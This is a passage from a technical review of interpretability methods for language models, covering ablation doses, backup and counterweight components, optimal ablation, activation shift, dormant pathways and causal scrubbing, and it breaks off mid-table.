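Here m is the midpoint between the core's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement in question. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is present, and at −1 it has the partner's value. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose λ, but researchers seldom choose that dose. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, zeroing it gives λ = −3, far beyond the −1 that corresponds to the false statement.

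At each dose they measured the contribution E of various later components to the verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, it followed roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A negative slope γ means that the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and the paper calls such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the normal run, summed over true and false statements. The fitted line puts its contribution at about −0.4 when the core carries no information, so removing the signal eliminated most of the neuron's negative contribution but did not make it positive. When the core's signal was reversed (λ = −1), the neuron contributed +1.1.

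These results are good evidence that counterweights exist in several models and that ablations release them. They don't show how common counterweights are, because the researchers selected components whose outputs directly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The straight line is only approximate, and a curve predicted the withheld doses better. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statements, so if a backup switched on sharply but at a different dose for each statement, the average could still rise smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out components that have almost no response in the normal run and activate only under ablation.

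### Are the original backups counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small, changing the signal in two of the three name movers. Of the ten heads from the published circuit in later layers, seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Five of those seven were backup name movers. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling already active in the normal run.

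A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer. For example, a head with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.1 in the normal run and 0.2 when the core carries no signal, so it helps in both cases, and helps more when the core fails. "Backup" is a reasonable name for such a head, even if its response is gradual. The head with by far the steepest slope fits the idea of an opposing force much better. It is one of two heads that Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers because they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

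Direct measurements also suggest that the backups do more than stop opposing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the eight documented backups together contributed 0.57 logits to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after all three name movers were removed. If the backups had only stopped opposing the right name, their contribution would have started below zero and risen no higher than zero.

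Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each mechanism contributes. They used the same kind of sentence and split the loss in the right name's lead into four terms:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the loss at the output and D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads no longer make. R is the release of heads that normally suppress the predicted name, B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. When the researchers zeroed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads of GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 was release and 0.51 was the response of other components. The 0.51 may also include the release of some suppressors, because B covers every component that the researchers had not classed as one.

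The mix of backup and released suppression depended strongly on the model. In Pythia-410M, damage of 0.80 logits left the lead slightly larger than before. When the researchers held the main responding heads at their normal outputs, the damage still reduced the lead by only 0.08 logits. When they held the suppressing heads too, it reduced the lead by 0.73, so most of the small model's robustness came from released suppression. In Pythia-12B, similar damage reduced the lead by 0.58 logits with no heads held, 0.88 with the responding heads held, and 1.02 with both groups held. The larger model had much less suppression to release and its backup heads mattered more, so a single explanation of self-repair is unlikely to fit both models.

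### Conditional co-ablation

Finding backups by ablating one component at a time is difficult for the reason the OR gate illustrates. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same (zero) ablation effect in an intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate twice. For a candidate u and a set of main components S:

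score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The effect of removing u is a squared measure of how much the model's output probabilities change. The score is this effect when S is missing minus the effect when S is present. A backup has a small effect while S is present and a larger one when S is missing, so its score is positive. An irrelevant component has no effect in either condition, so it scores zero. The method needs the subtraction so that a component that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero. A counterweight to S has a smaller effect when S is missing, because it has nothing left to oppose, so its score is negative.

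Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads as candidates. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking of heads | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.60 |
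| Best of the other intact-model methods | 0.67 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.76 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |

The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to the loss of any three important heads. When the researchers repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the average AUC fell to 0.40. The result also doesn't depend on the normalisation effect, since holding the scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.98.

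The high AUC partly reflects agreement between similar measurements, though. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their direct effects after the name movers were removed, and the score that reached 0.97 was closely modelled on that procedure. Interfering with the selected heads gives more independent evidence. Removing the name movers alone lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing them together with the documented backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two removals did separately. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

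Holding a component at its normal output shows that its response accounts for some of the repair, but not what kind of repair it is. In the earlier example, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5 whether we hold the backup at 0 or the counterweight at −0.3. The sign of the conditional score distinguishes the two cases.

Evidence that the method works elsewhere is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with measured repair in 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The method also requires the researcher to know the main components already. With a true OR gate, there is no obvious place to start, because removing either A or B alone has no effect.

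### Which joint ablations separate the cases

If removing component A does little harm, A may be unused, duplicated, partly compensated or counterweighted, depending on how another component, B, behaves with and without A. The table below shows changes in the correct answer's logit. In the first row, B contributes 0.5 by itself. In the second, A and B each supply the same 0.5, which counts only once. The last two rows use the backup and the counterweight from the earlier table.

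| A is | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Both minus the sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Duplicated by B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Partly compensated by B | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Counterweighted by B | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

A researcher who removes only A cannot distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. Removing A and B together isn't enough either, because the first three rows all lose 0.5. Comparing this with the single removals shows whether A and B interact, but the interaction is the same for the backup and the counterweight. To distinguish those two, a researcher has to look at what happens when B alone is removed. If the right answer's logit rises, B was opposing that answer in the normal run, whereas B is a backup if removing it has an effect only once A is gone.

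Real components can fall between these rows. A head might help slightly in the normal run and more after an ablation, as the backup name movers do on average. It might also oppose the right answer at first and then support it after the ablation. Changing A in steps and recording B's contribution on each prompt would show whether B responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. The analysis should use logits and hold the final normalisation fixed, because decision thresholds and rescaling can both look like an interaction between A and B.

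"Unused" is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires that A make no difference in combination with any other component. If three components carry copies of a signal, removing any two does no harm, and whole groups of neurons may be able to replace one another. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. A researcher can usually say only that A had no detectable backup among the combinations tested.

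## Does the intervention push the network into states it never normally reaches?

Ablating a component can give a misleading result even when the component has no backup, because the replacement value may itself push the network's activations outside their normal range.

### Zeros and ordinary values

A disagreement between two replacement values is often the first sign of trouble. In the test on capital cities by Yavuz, zeroing 12 neurons cut the model's margin by 27 percent, but values from other capital questions did almost no harm. Three hypotheses about the neurons predict different results:

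| The neurons | After zeroing | With values from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for the answer | No damage | No damage |
| Supply a steady signal that the answer needs | Damage | No damage |
| Carry information about the particular capital | Damage | Damage |

Both results fit only if the neurons carry a steady signal that changes little from question to question. Replacing their activations with an average over other capital questions also did almost no harm. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Zeroing the same 12 neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24 percent. If the neurons stored facts about particular capitals, they should have mattered more for some questions than for others.

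Setting these neurons to zero moves them about 21 times as far from their typical value as an ordinary question does, so activation shift could explain some of the damage. Yavuz also zeroed every possible subset of the 12 neurons, and the damage from each subset was almost exactly the sum of the damage from its members. This looks more like the gradual loss of a steady signal than a sudden breakdown. Replacing the neurons with a constant equal to their average contribution would probably change almost nothing on these questions. Whether the model needs the neurons therefore depends on whether removing them also removes that average contribution.

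Whether the neurons count as steady also depends on which questions are compared. These questions all had the same two-option format, so the neurons could carry information that the questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. Replacing the neurons' values with values from a different kind of task would test this.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a much more extreme case. In Llama2-7B, up to four of the about 40,000 numbers in the residual stream for a short sentence are far larger than the rest. The largest is around 2,500, while a typical one is 0.2. These massive activations first appear after layer 2, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and stay nearly constant until layer 30. At the layer where they first appear, the researchers set them to zero or to their averages, then measured perplexity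 on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Massive activations | Llama2-7B perplexity | Llama2-7B accuracy | Llama2-13B perplexity | Llama2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act as biases, fixed numbers that the later layers need but that carry no information about the input. Most attention in those layers goes to the tokens that hold the massive activations, so removing these activations disturbs attention throughout the rest of the model.

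The average has to come from the right positions. Averaging the same coordinate over all the tokens in a 4,096-token sequence would give a value around 1, so "mean ablation" would be nearly the same as zeroing. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), which applies the same tests to other models, including GPT-2 and Falcon-7B, uses separate averages for starting tokens and for all others.

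Massive activations may also explain why some layers look indispensable in deletion experiments. A layer that creates one supplies a constant that was present throughout the training of every later layer. Deleting that layer could ruin the model even if it computed nothing else important. Restoring the constant after deleting the layer would show how much of the damage came from losing the constant.

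### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, and spoofing adds misleading information. Suppose a component carries the information that a prompt is about the Colosseum, and a researcher replaces its output with the one it produces for a prompt about the Louvre. This deletes the correct landmark and adds a wrong one. If other components still carry information about the Colosseum, the conflict may also produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

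To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, the paper replaces the component's output with the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the model's normal prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction when the component's output is replaced with a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower average loss than the best constant a. Suppose the only possible values of a give average losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Choosing among them at random gives an average between 0.1 and 0.8, so it can't beat always choosing the first. The same argument applies to replacing the output with zero, its mean, or a value resampled from an unrelated input.

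The paper compared these methods on GPT-2 small, using the sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent as much loss as zeroing, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. So almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component could be avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt. The paper attributes all of this excess to spoofing. That label is a little misleading for components like Yavuz's neurons, because zeroing them removes a constant that the model depends on and does not necessarily suggest a different input.

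Another method replaces a component's output with its value on a sentence that has the same structure but different names, so most of the surrounding information still fits. Optimal ablation ranked components similarly to this method, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing. Matched sentences are often hard to construct, however, while optimal ablation works on any set of inputs.

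Researchers have to search for the constant, because no formula gives it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, starts from the component's average and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples stops improving. It minimises the loss on the correct answers rather than the difference from the original predictions, so its constant could make the model more accurate while changing what it does, which would make it a poor test of whether the original behaviour survives the intervention.

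If zeroing a component makes a network fail but the network keeps working with the optimal constant, the failure was not good evidence that the network needed the component's information. If the network also fails with the optimal constant, no other fixed value would have done better on average, assuming the search found the best one. Interpreting a success requires more caution, because the researcher chose the constant to keep the network working. The definition doesn't restrict the constant to the component's ordinary range, so the search could settle on an unusual value that happens to trigger a helpful response in later layers. As with means and resampled values, success also doesn't show whether the network needs the component's steady output.

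### When different replacements agree

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) checked whether their main result depended on the replacement value. They studied 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they found the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons that seemed to matter most, then ablated those neurons while the model did a different task. If the domains rely on separate neurons, the ablation should hurt performance more when the two tasks belong to the same domain.

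They usually replaced each neuron's value with its value on an altered version of the same problem that had a different right answer, such as one about "the key" instead of "the keys". In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the experiment using means and zeros as the replacement values. Each cell below gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

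| Neurons important for | Altered problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage differed in size by up to a factor of eight, but in every case it was greater within a domain. Values from the altered problem did the most damage, and Han and colleagues explain that such values push the model towards a wrong answer. The selection method also contributes, because it ranked neurons by the estimated effect of this same replacement. Neither zeros nor means were consistently more damaging than the other.

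The second number in each cell measures survival. When the researchers ablated the language neurons, the model lost less than one point on the other domains' tasks, whichever of the three replacements they used. This makes it much less likely that survival depended on a peculiarity of one replacement value, though backups could still have compensated in all three cases.

Han and colleagues prefer values from the altered problem because, they write, this keeps activations within the model's natural distribution. This is true of each neuron separately, but not necessarily of the neurons in combination.

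### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that replacing some coordinates with ordinary values can produce a state that is not ordinary. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie in a disc of radius r around a centre point. On one input they are at (r, 0) relative to the centre, and on another at (0, r). Both points are on the edge of the disc. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

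√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Both coordinates have ordinary values, but the combination lies well outside the disc. If ordinary activations fill the disc evenly, just under 10 percent of random mixtures land outside it. Grant and colleagues show that exhaustive mixing eventually produces points outside a region of almost any shape. The exceptions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. Resampling one neuron and leaving the rest alone also mixes coordinates from different activations.

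They also measured the shift in real models for three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. In each case, the altered activations differed more from ordinary ones than the ordinary ones differed from each other.

Some shifts in an activation h don't affect the next layer's result. If that layer multiplies h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call a shift like this harmless for claims about the layer's overall computation. A pernicious shift activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

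They illustrate this with a small circuit that predicts class A if the total activity of three units is positive. On ordinary inputs from class A, only the first or the second unit is active. The third unit adds its first two inputs, subtracts the other two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is silent on every ordinary input. To turn a class B input into class A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs

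0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

and the other two output zero. The circuit predicts class A, as the researcher hoped, but entirely through a unit that plays no part in recognising real examples of class A.

In another example, Grant and colleagues added an input representing context and a third possible class, C. When the context value was below 0.75, the altered circuit still predicted A. Between 0.75 and 1 it predicted C, which the unaltered circuit never does when the value is below 1. A researcher who tested only low values would see no side effects. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that ruling one out would mean testing every possible context.

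Activation shift can therefore cause two opposite errors. It can break a network that didn't need the altered part, which makes the part look more important than it was. It can also let the network produce the expected answer through a computation it doesn't normally use, which makes the success look like evidence about the normal computation. The comparisons of zeros, means and optimal constants mostly concern the first error. Evidence about the second comes from a different kind of experiment.

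### Dormant pathways

A network may store a piece of information along a direction that mixes many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction v of length 1 until copying the activation along it from prompt A into prompt B changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. If p_A and p_B are the positions of the two activations along v, the altered activation is

activation on B + (p_A − p_B) · v

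Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't use. Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h_1 + 2·h_2 + 1·h_3

A small network has three hidden units, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal. The first is called disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and copies in the activation from a run on the input 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5, even though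 the third unit is still 1. Replacing the first two units completely, with 5 and 0, would have left the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and the name movers use it to choose the right one. The researchers used DAS to look for this information in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after that layer. They measured how much each replacement reduced the right name's lead over the other name. A reduction above 100 percent means the other name scored higher on average.

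| What they replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the lead, but replacing a single direction within it nearly halved the lead. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test.

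Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these are facts about how networks spread information over many neurons rather than illusions. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the way to 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

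The 20 percent comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the equation for DAS requires, the output moves to 5, but rescaling the misleading direction's remainder does the same. The toy network has one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer, (0, 2, 1), can affect it, and both remainders point that way. We therefore can't use the test to distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the result there isn't determined in advance.

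Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying along the MLP direction changed which name the model predicted in only 4.2 percent of cases. They take this as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in one name's lead over the other, since several components usually contribute to the same behavior and changing one may not be enough to reverse the answer. The objection is stronger against Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may work only for the pair it was trained on.

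The result for the whole MLP is the hardest part of the GPT-2 evidence to dismiss. If the MLP's ordinary variation had passed the order of the names on to later layers, replacing the whole MLP should have reduced the lead at least slightly. The MLP may contain two signals about the order that normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is an equivalent description, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain such pairs. If they did, a network could keep working after a whole component was replaced, even though that component carried relevant information, because the signals inside it had cancelled.

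### Planting a wrong route on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the right mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one position and succeeded if the model then gave the answer for a partner prompt.

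A planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit outputs 0 on all of them and the model's behaviour doesn't change. An intervention that moves x further along u than any prompt does will switch the unit on, and the unit may then push the model towards one of the answers. The researchers could also turn the planted units off. If a successful intervention failed without them, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

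They ran 1,405,500 interventions and tested several ways of picking out these wrong-mechanism successes. The simplest was to measure the distance from the altered activation to the nearest ordinary one. A more elaborate method looked at what happened afterwards. For each later MLP neuron, it recorded the range of values on ordinary prompts with the same answer. It then repeated the intervention, clamping every later neuron to its range, and calculated

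score = margin lost through clamping / typical margin

Suppose an intervention gives "she" a lead of 4 logits, clamping cuts the lead to 1, and the typical lead is 3. Clamping removed 3 logits, which equals the typical lead, so the score is 1. Activity outside the normal ranges had therefore supported "she" as much as a normal prompt does. The table gives the range of AUC values across models and tasks, where guessing would give 0.5.

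| Where the planted units send their output | Distance to nearest ordinary activation | Clamping later neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the answers or another token | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Into one existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 |
| Into 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Into 128 neurons, each kept within its normal range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 |

Distance was often worse than guessing at identifying wrong-mechanism successes, because these tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small disturbance change the answer, while a genuine change of answer often takes a larger one. Distance also fails to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. In a smaller artificial network, thresholds that caught 90 percent of the harmful shifts also flagged at least 93 percent of the harmless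 ones. Clamping flagged none of the harmless shifts, because they had no effect on later layers that could be clamped.

This is a problem for remedies that only keep altered activations close to ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a penalty for distance from ordinary activations, and in a 7-billion-parameter model the shift became smaller with no loss of accuracy. However, they warn that a smaller shift does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

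Clamping scores highly partly because it switches off planted units that send their output directly to the answers, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the cases. The last row of the table is the more serious test, because no neuron leaves its normal range and only the combination of values is unusual, as in the disc example. On this test, clamping did well for "is" and "are" in GPT-2 but scored no higher than 0.70 anywhere else. Another version first moved each layer's activations towards the 30 most similar ordinary ones. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models, but it remained at 0.48 for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

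Trained interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. In the "he" and "she" task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS on models whose pathways pushed some neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. When they added a penalty for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers, that share fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The model's own mechanism had therefore been available without the penalty, but the planted pathways were easier for DAS to use.

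### How common are unnatural routes in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show what can happen but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran interventions on the unmodified models and counted the successes for which clamping removed more than a typical margin. These made up at most 0.8 percent of successes for each of four standard methods, including DAS and replacing the whole residual stream at one position.

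Liu and Chen also tried to make DAS rely on activity outside the normal ranges by barring it from the direction it had originally found and from the directions along which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, barring just one direction of high variation still left 2,232 successes, and none of them relied on such activity, probably because the genuine signal extended beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 percent of the restricted successes in the "is" and "are" task did rely on it (49 of 154 in one version and 47 of 155 in another). All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, late in the network. Liu and Chen call them candidates because clamping can set off self-repair, which can give a misleading estimate of how much the decision depended on the unusual activity.

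To test how sensitive this count is, they applied it to the models with planted pathways. It detected 80 to 94 percent of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when some neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when all neurons stayed within it. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom push individual neurons outside their normal range. They provide almost no evidence about whether the interventions produce unusual combinations of normal values.

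### From changed answers to preserved ones

Most of this evidence about hidden pathways comes from interventions designed to change an answer, which have to overcome whatever in the network still supports the old one. In a survival experiment, the answer is supposed to stay the same, so there is usually less need for an unnatural route to explain the result. When a researcher deletes a middle layer, for example, the network still receives the original prompt, and most of the support for the original answer remains. Deletion also involves no training that could find a dormant pathway.

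This reassurance is weaker when researchers choose an intervention because the network still performs well under it. Optimal ablation chooses its constant this way. Searching for a valid arrangement of layers for each maths question is similar, as is any pruning method that tries many sets of layers and keeps the best. These methods differ from DAS, but their searches could also find an unusual route that works.

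Zeroing a part can break the network by putting it into an abnormal state, so failure after zeroing is weak evidence that the network needed the part's information, as the massive activations show. If the network still works after zeroing, that is often stronger evidence of robustness than if it works after a milder replacement, because it has kept working despite both the missing information and any abnormal state. This doesn't always hold, because zeroing can also help preserve the answer by rescaling what remains in the final normalisation.

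Researchers could adapt clamping to survival experiments by ablating a component, clamping the later neurons to their ranges on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and checking whether the network still gives that answer. If it does, the answer's survival doesn't depend on any later neuron leaving its range. If it doesn't, the interpretation depends on which prompts set the ranges. GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in general text, but they do less of it in the name-completion task until the main heads are ablated. Their response could therefore fall outside ranges taken from that task alone but within ranges taken from general text. The test would also have to cover attention heads, because Liu and Chen clamped only MLP neurons.

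## Can robustness test a specific account of what the network computes?

If a network still works after a single ablation, that rules out few hypotheses about the altered part. Researchers can learn more by starting from a detailed hypothesis about what each part computes. If the hypothesis is right, many internal values should be interchangeable between inputs, and the network should keep working when a researcher swaps them all at once. A drop in performance then suggests that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this idea into a general procedure in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) because researchers were judging explanations of networks by ad hoc checks.

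### Working backwards from the answer

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's steps, a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand, and a list matching parts of the network to steps in the smaller graph. The hypothesis assumes that parts missing from the list are irrelevant. The list implies only that a part's outputs on two inputs are interchangeable if the matching step gives the same result on both. It doesn't have to state how the part encodes its information.

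Suppose a network receives three digits, x1, x2 and x3, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and answers yes if x1 or x2 exceeds 4. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether x1 exceeds 4, part B checks whether x2 does, part D answers yes if either check succeeds, and x3 is irrelevant. The procedure starts from a reference input, say (7, 2, 9), for which the right answer is yes, and works backwards:

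1. Under the hypothesis, D carries only the answer, so pick a random input with the same answer, such as (3, 8, 1).
2. In that input x1 doesn't exceed 4, so compute A from a random input in which it also doesn't, such as (1, 6, 0).
3. In (3, 8, 1) x2 does exceed 4, so compute B from a random input in which it also does, such as (9, 5, 5).
4. Take x3 from any input at all.
5. Run the rest of the network on these values and compare its answer with the right answer for the reference input.

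A now receives 1 and B receives 5, so the network still answers yes, although neither digit comes from the reference input. Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and compare the average performance with a random baseline, in which they pair each of the network's answers with the right answer to some other input:

share recovered = (scrubbed − baseline) / (original − baseline)

In the example, 75 percent of inputs have the answer yes, so the baseline accuracy is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent. The table compares three hypotheses.

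| Hypothesis | Accuracy after scrubbing | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| x3 is irrelevant | 100% | 100% |
| x2 is irrelevant | 75% | 33% |
| The network checks whether x1 exceeds 5 or x2 exceeds 4 | 91.7% | 78% |

If x2 is replaced at random, the answer stays right for the half of inputs in which x1 exceeds 4. For the other half, the answer depends on the new x2 and is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 75 percent. This recovers (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or one third, of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, though 75 percent might look respectable without the baseline.

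The hypothesis in the last row has the wrong threshold for x1, so it treats a 5 as interchangeable with the digits from 0 to 4. The resulting swaps change the outcome of the x1 check for one input in six, and in half of those cases the change doesn't affect the output because x2 exceeds 4. A feature that closely resembles the real one can therefore score well. If the two features always agreed on the test inputs, causal scrubbing could not distinguish them.

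### An account of induction that recovered 35 percent

Induction means continuing a repeated sequence the way it continued before. If "Dursley" appears early in a text as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", a model that reaches "urs" again can predict "ley". In the standard account, an attention head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in the next layer uses these records to locate the token that followed the earlier "urs", which is "ley", and copies it.

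An attention head determines how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one, and the information it copies is called the value. In the standard account, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token being copied.

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the full report of Redwood's experiments by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, tests these claims in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs, at positions where induction was likely to help. The model's loss there was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 gap, so their baseline differs from the one in the digit example.

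| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, but variation in where they attend is irrelevant | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads keep their full behaviour for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
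| Three of the four behave as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head has a typical and an atypical pattern | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account leaves out a lot. The induction heads also use information from other heads and from more than one preceding token, perhaps to check that a longer sequence matches. The original description may still have been useful. When Chan and colleagues described the experiment to some researchers who had earlier published on induction heads, those researchers guessed the low score roughly right.

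An explanation with a lower score can be better if it is more specific. The version that recovered 91 percent did so partly by leaving four heads alone, and Chan and colleagues were unhappy with how little it specified. They preferred to explain three of those heads as copying information about the current token, even though the score fell to 86 percent.

In every row, the combined score for all three claims is within two points of the product of their separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. If that pattern held for larger hypotheses, twenty claims that each recovered 95 percent would together recover about 36 percent. A low overall score can therefore come from many small inaccuracies, and testing the claims separately helps locate them.

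### The parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues also studied a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Their first hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. This hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the loss. However, the two heads in the first check also rejected strings that began with a closing parenthesis, even when the counts matched. Adding this condition to the hypothesis raised the score to 93 percent.

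The last column of the table applies the same formula to accuracy instead of loss.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy | Accuracy recovered |
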